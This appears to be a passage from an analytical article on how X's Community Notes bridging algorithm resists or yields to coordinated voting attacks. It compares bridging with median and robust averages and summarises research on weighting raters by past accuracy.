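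Five votes can be enough to hide a note that is near the threshold for display. Suppose 58 of 70 raters approve of a note, in equal proportions on both sides, which gives it a score of 0.42. Five "not helpful" votes from accounts that appear neutral would reduce the score to 0.38, and X would stop displaying the note. If 68 of the 70 had approved, the same votes would reduce the score only from 0.55 to 0.50. A small group can also vote on as many notes as it likes, so five accounts were enough to cover 84 posts.

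### Bridging compared with a robust average

A robust average limits the effect of false votes from any viewpoint as long as they are a minority, while bridging limits the effect of a crowd from one side, however large it is. The table shows how many attackers it would take to reverse the result under each method for a note with 70 honest ratings, divided equally between the sides. The median publishes a note when most raters find it helpful. The bridging results use the core formula without X's other safeguards.

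| Aim of the attack | Median | Bridging, attackers all at 0.5 | Bridging, attackers spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a note that every honest rater rejects | 71 | No number is enough | 216 |
| Hide a note that every honest rater approves | 70 | 25 | 19 |

Bridging protects much better against the publication of a bad note than against the removal of a good one. Most of this difference comes from the high threshold. An ordinary average that required 80% approval would have a similar imbalance, with 280 attackers needed to publish the bad note and 18 to hide the good one. Unlike an average, bridging can stop any number of attackers from publishing a note if they all appear to have the same viewpoint, but it loses this advantage if they can fake a range of viewpoints.

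Bridging can also increase the power of a few accounts. When all the honest votes come from one side, the first votes from the other side have an unusually large effect, as in the example where four votes raised a score from 0.28 to 0.42. A robust estimator might discount such votes as outliers, whereas a bridging algorithm gives them more weight because they could come from an honest minority, although it can't tell from the ratings alone whether they do.

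The two methods can work together, because bridging still has to combine the votes after adjusting for viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) explain in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that X's core formula combines them using essentially an ordinary average, in which every rater has equal weight. A penalty in the formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, much as Tournesol's regularised median does. But the formula treats new raters as neutral until they have voted enough to reveal a viewpoint, so their votes count almost entirely towards the note's score.

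The scale already limits extreme votes, as with five-star ratings, so replacing that average with a median or a trimmed mean would achieve less than it does for data whose values have no limits. Goyal and colleagues instead give more weight to raters whose past votes, after allowing for viewpoint, match the estimated quality of notes. They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, the method matched the accuracy of X's formula with 26–40% fewer ratings, and simulated coordinated attacks moved the targeted scores much less. A patient attacker could still earn influence by rating ordinary notes accurately, as under Resnick and Sami's system.

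Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to consistent raters, whether or not they agree with the majority. This would protect honest dissenters, but Goyal and colleagues warn that any system that treats consistency as quality can rate a predictable partisan as reliable. The accounts in *Gaming Consensus* might receive more weight under such a rule, since their ratings of ordinary notes were close to what the algorithm would predict for someone with the viewpoint they were faking.
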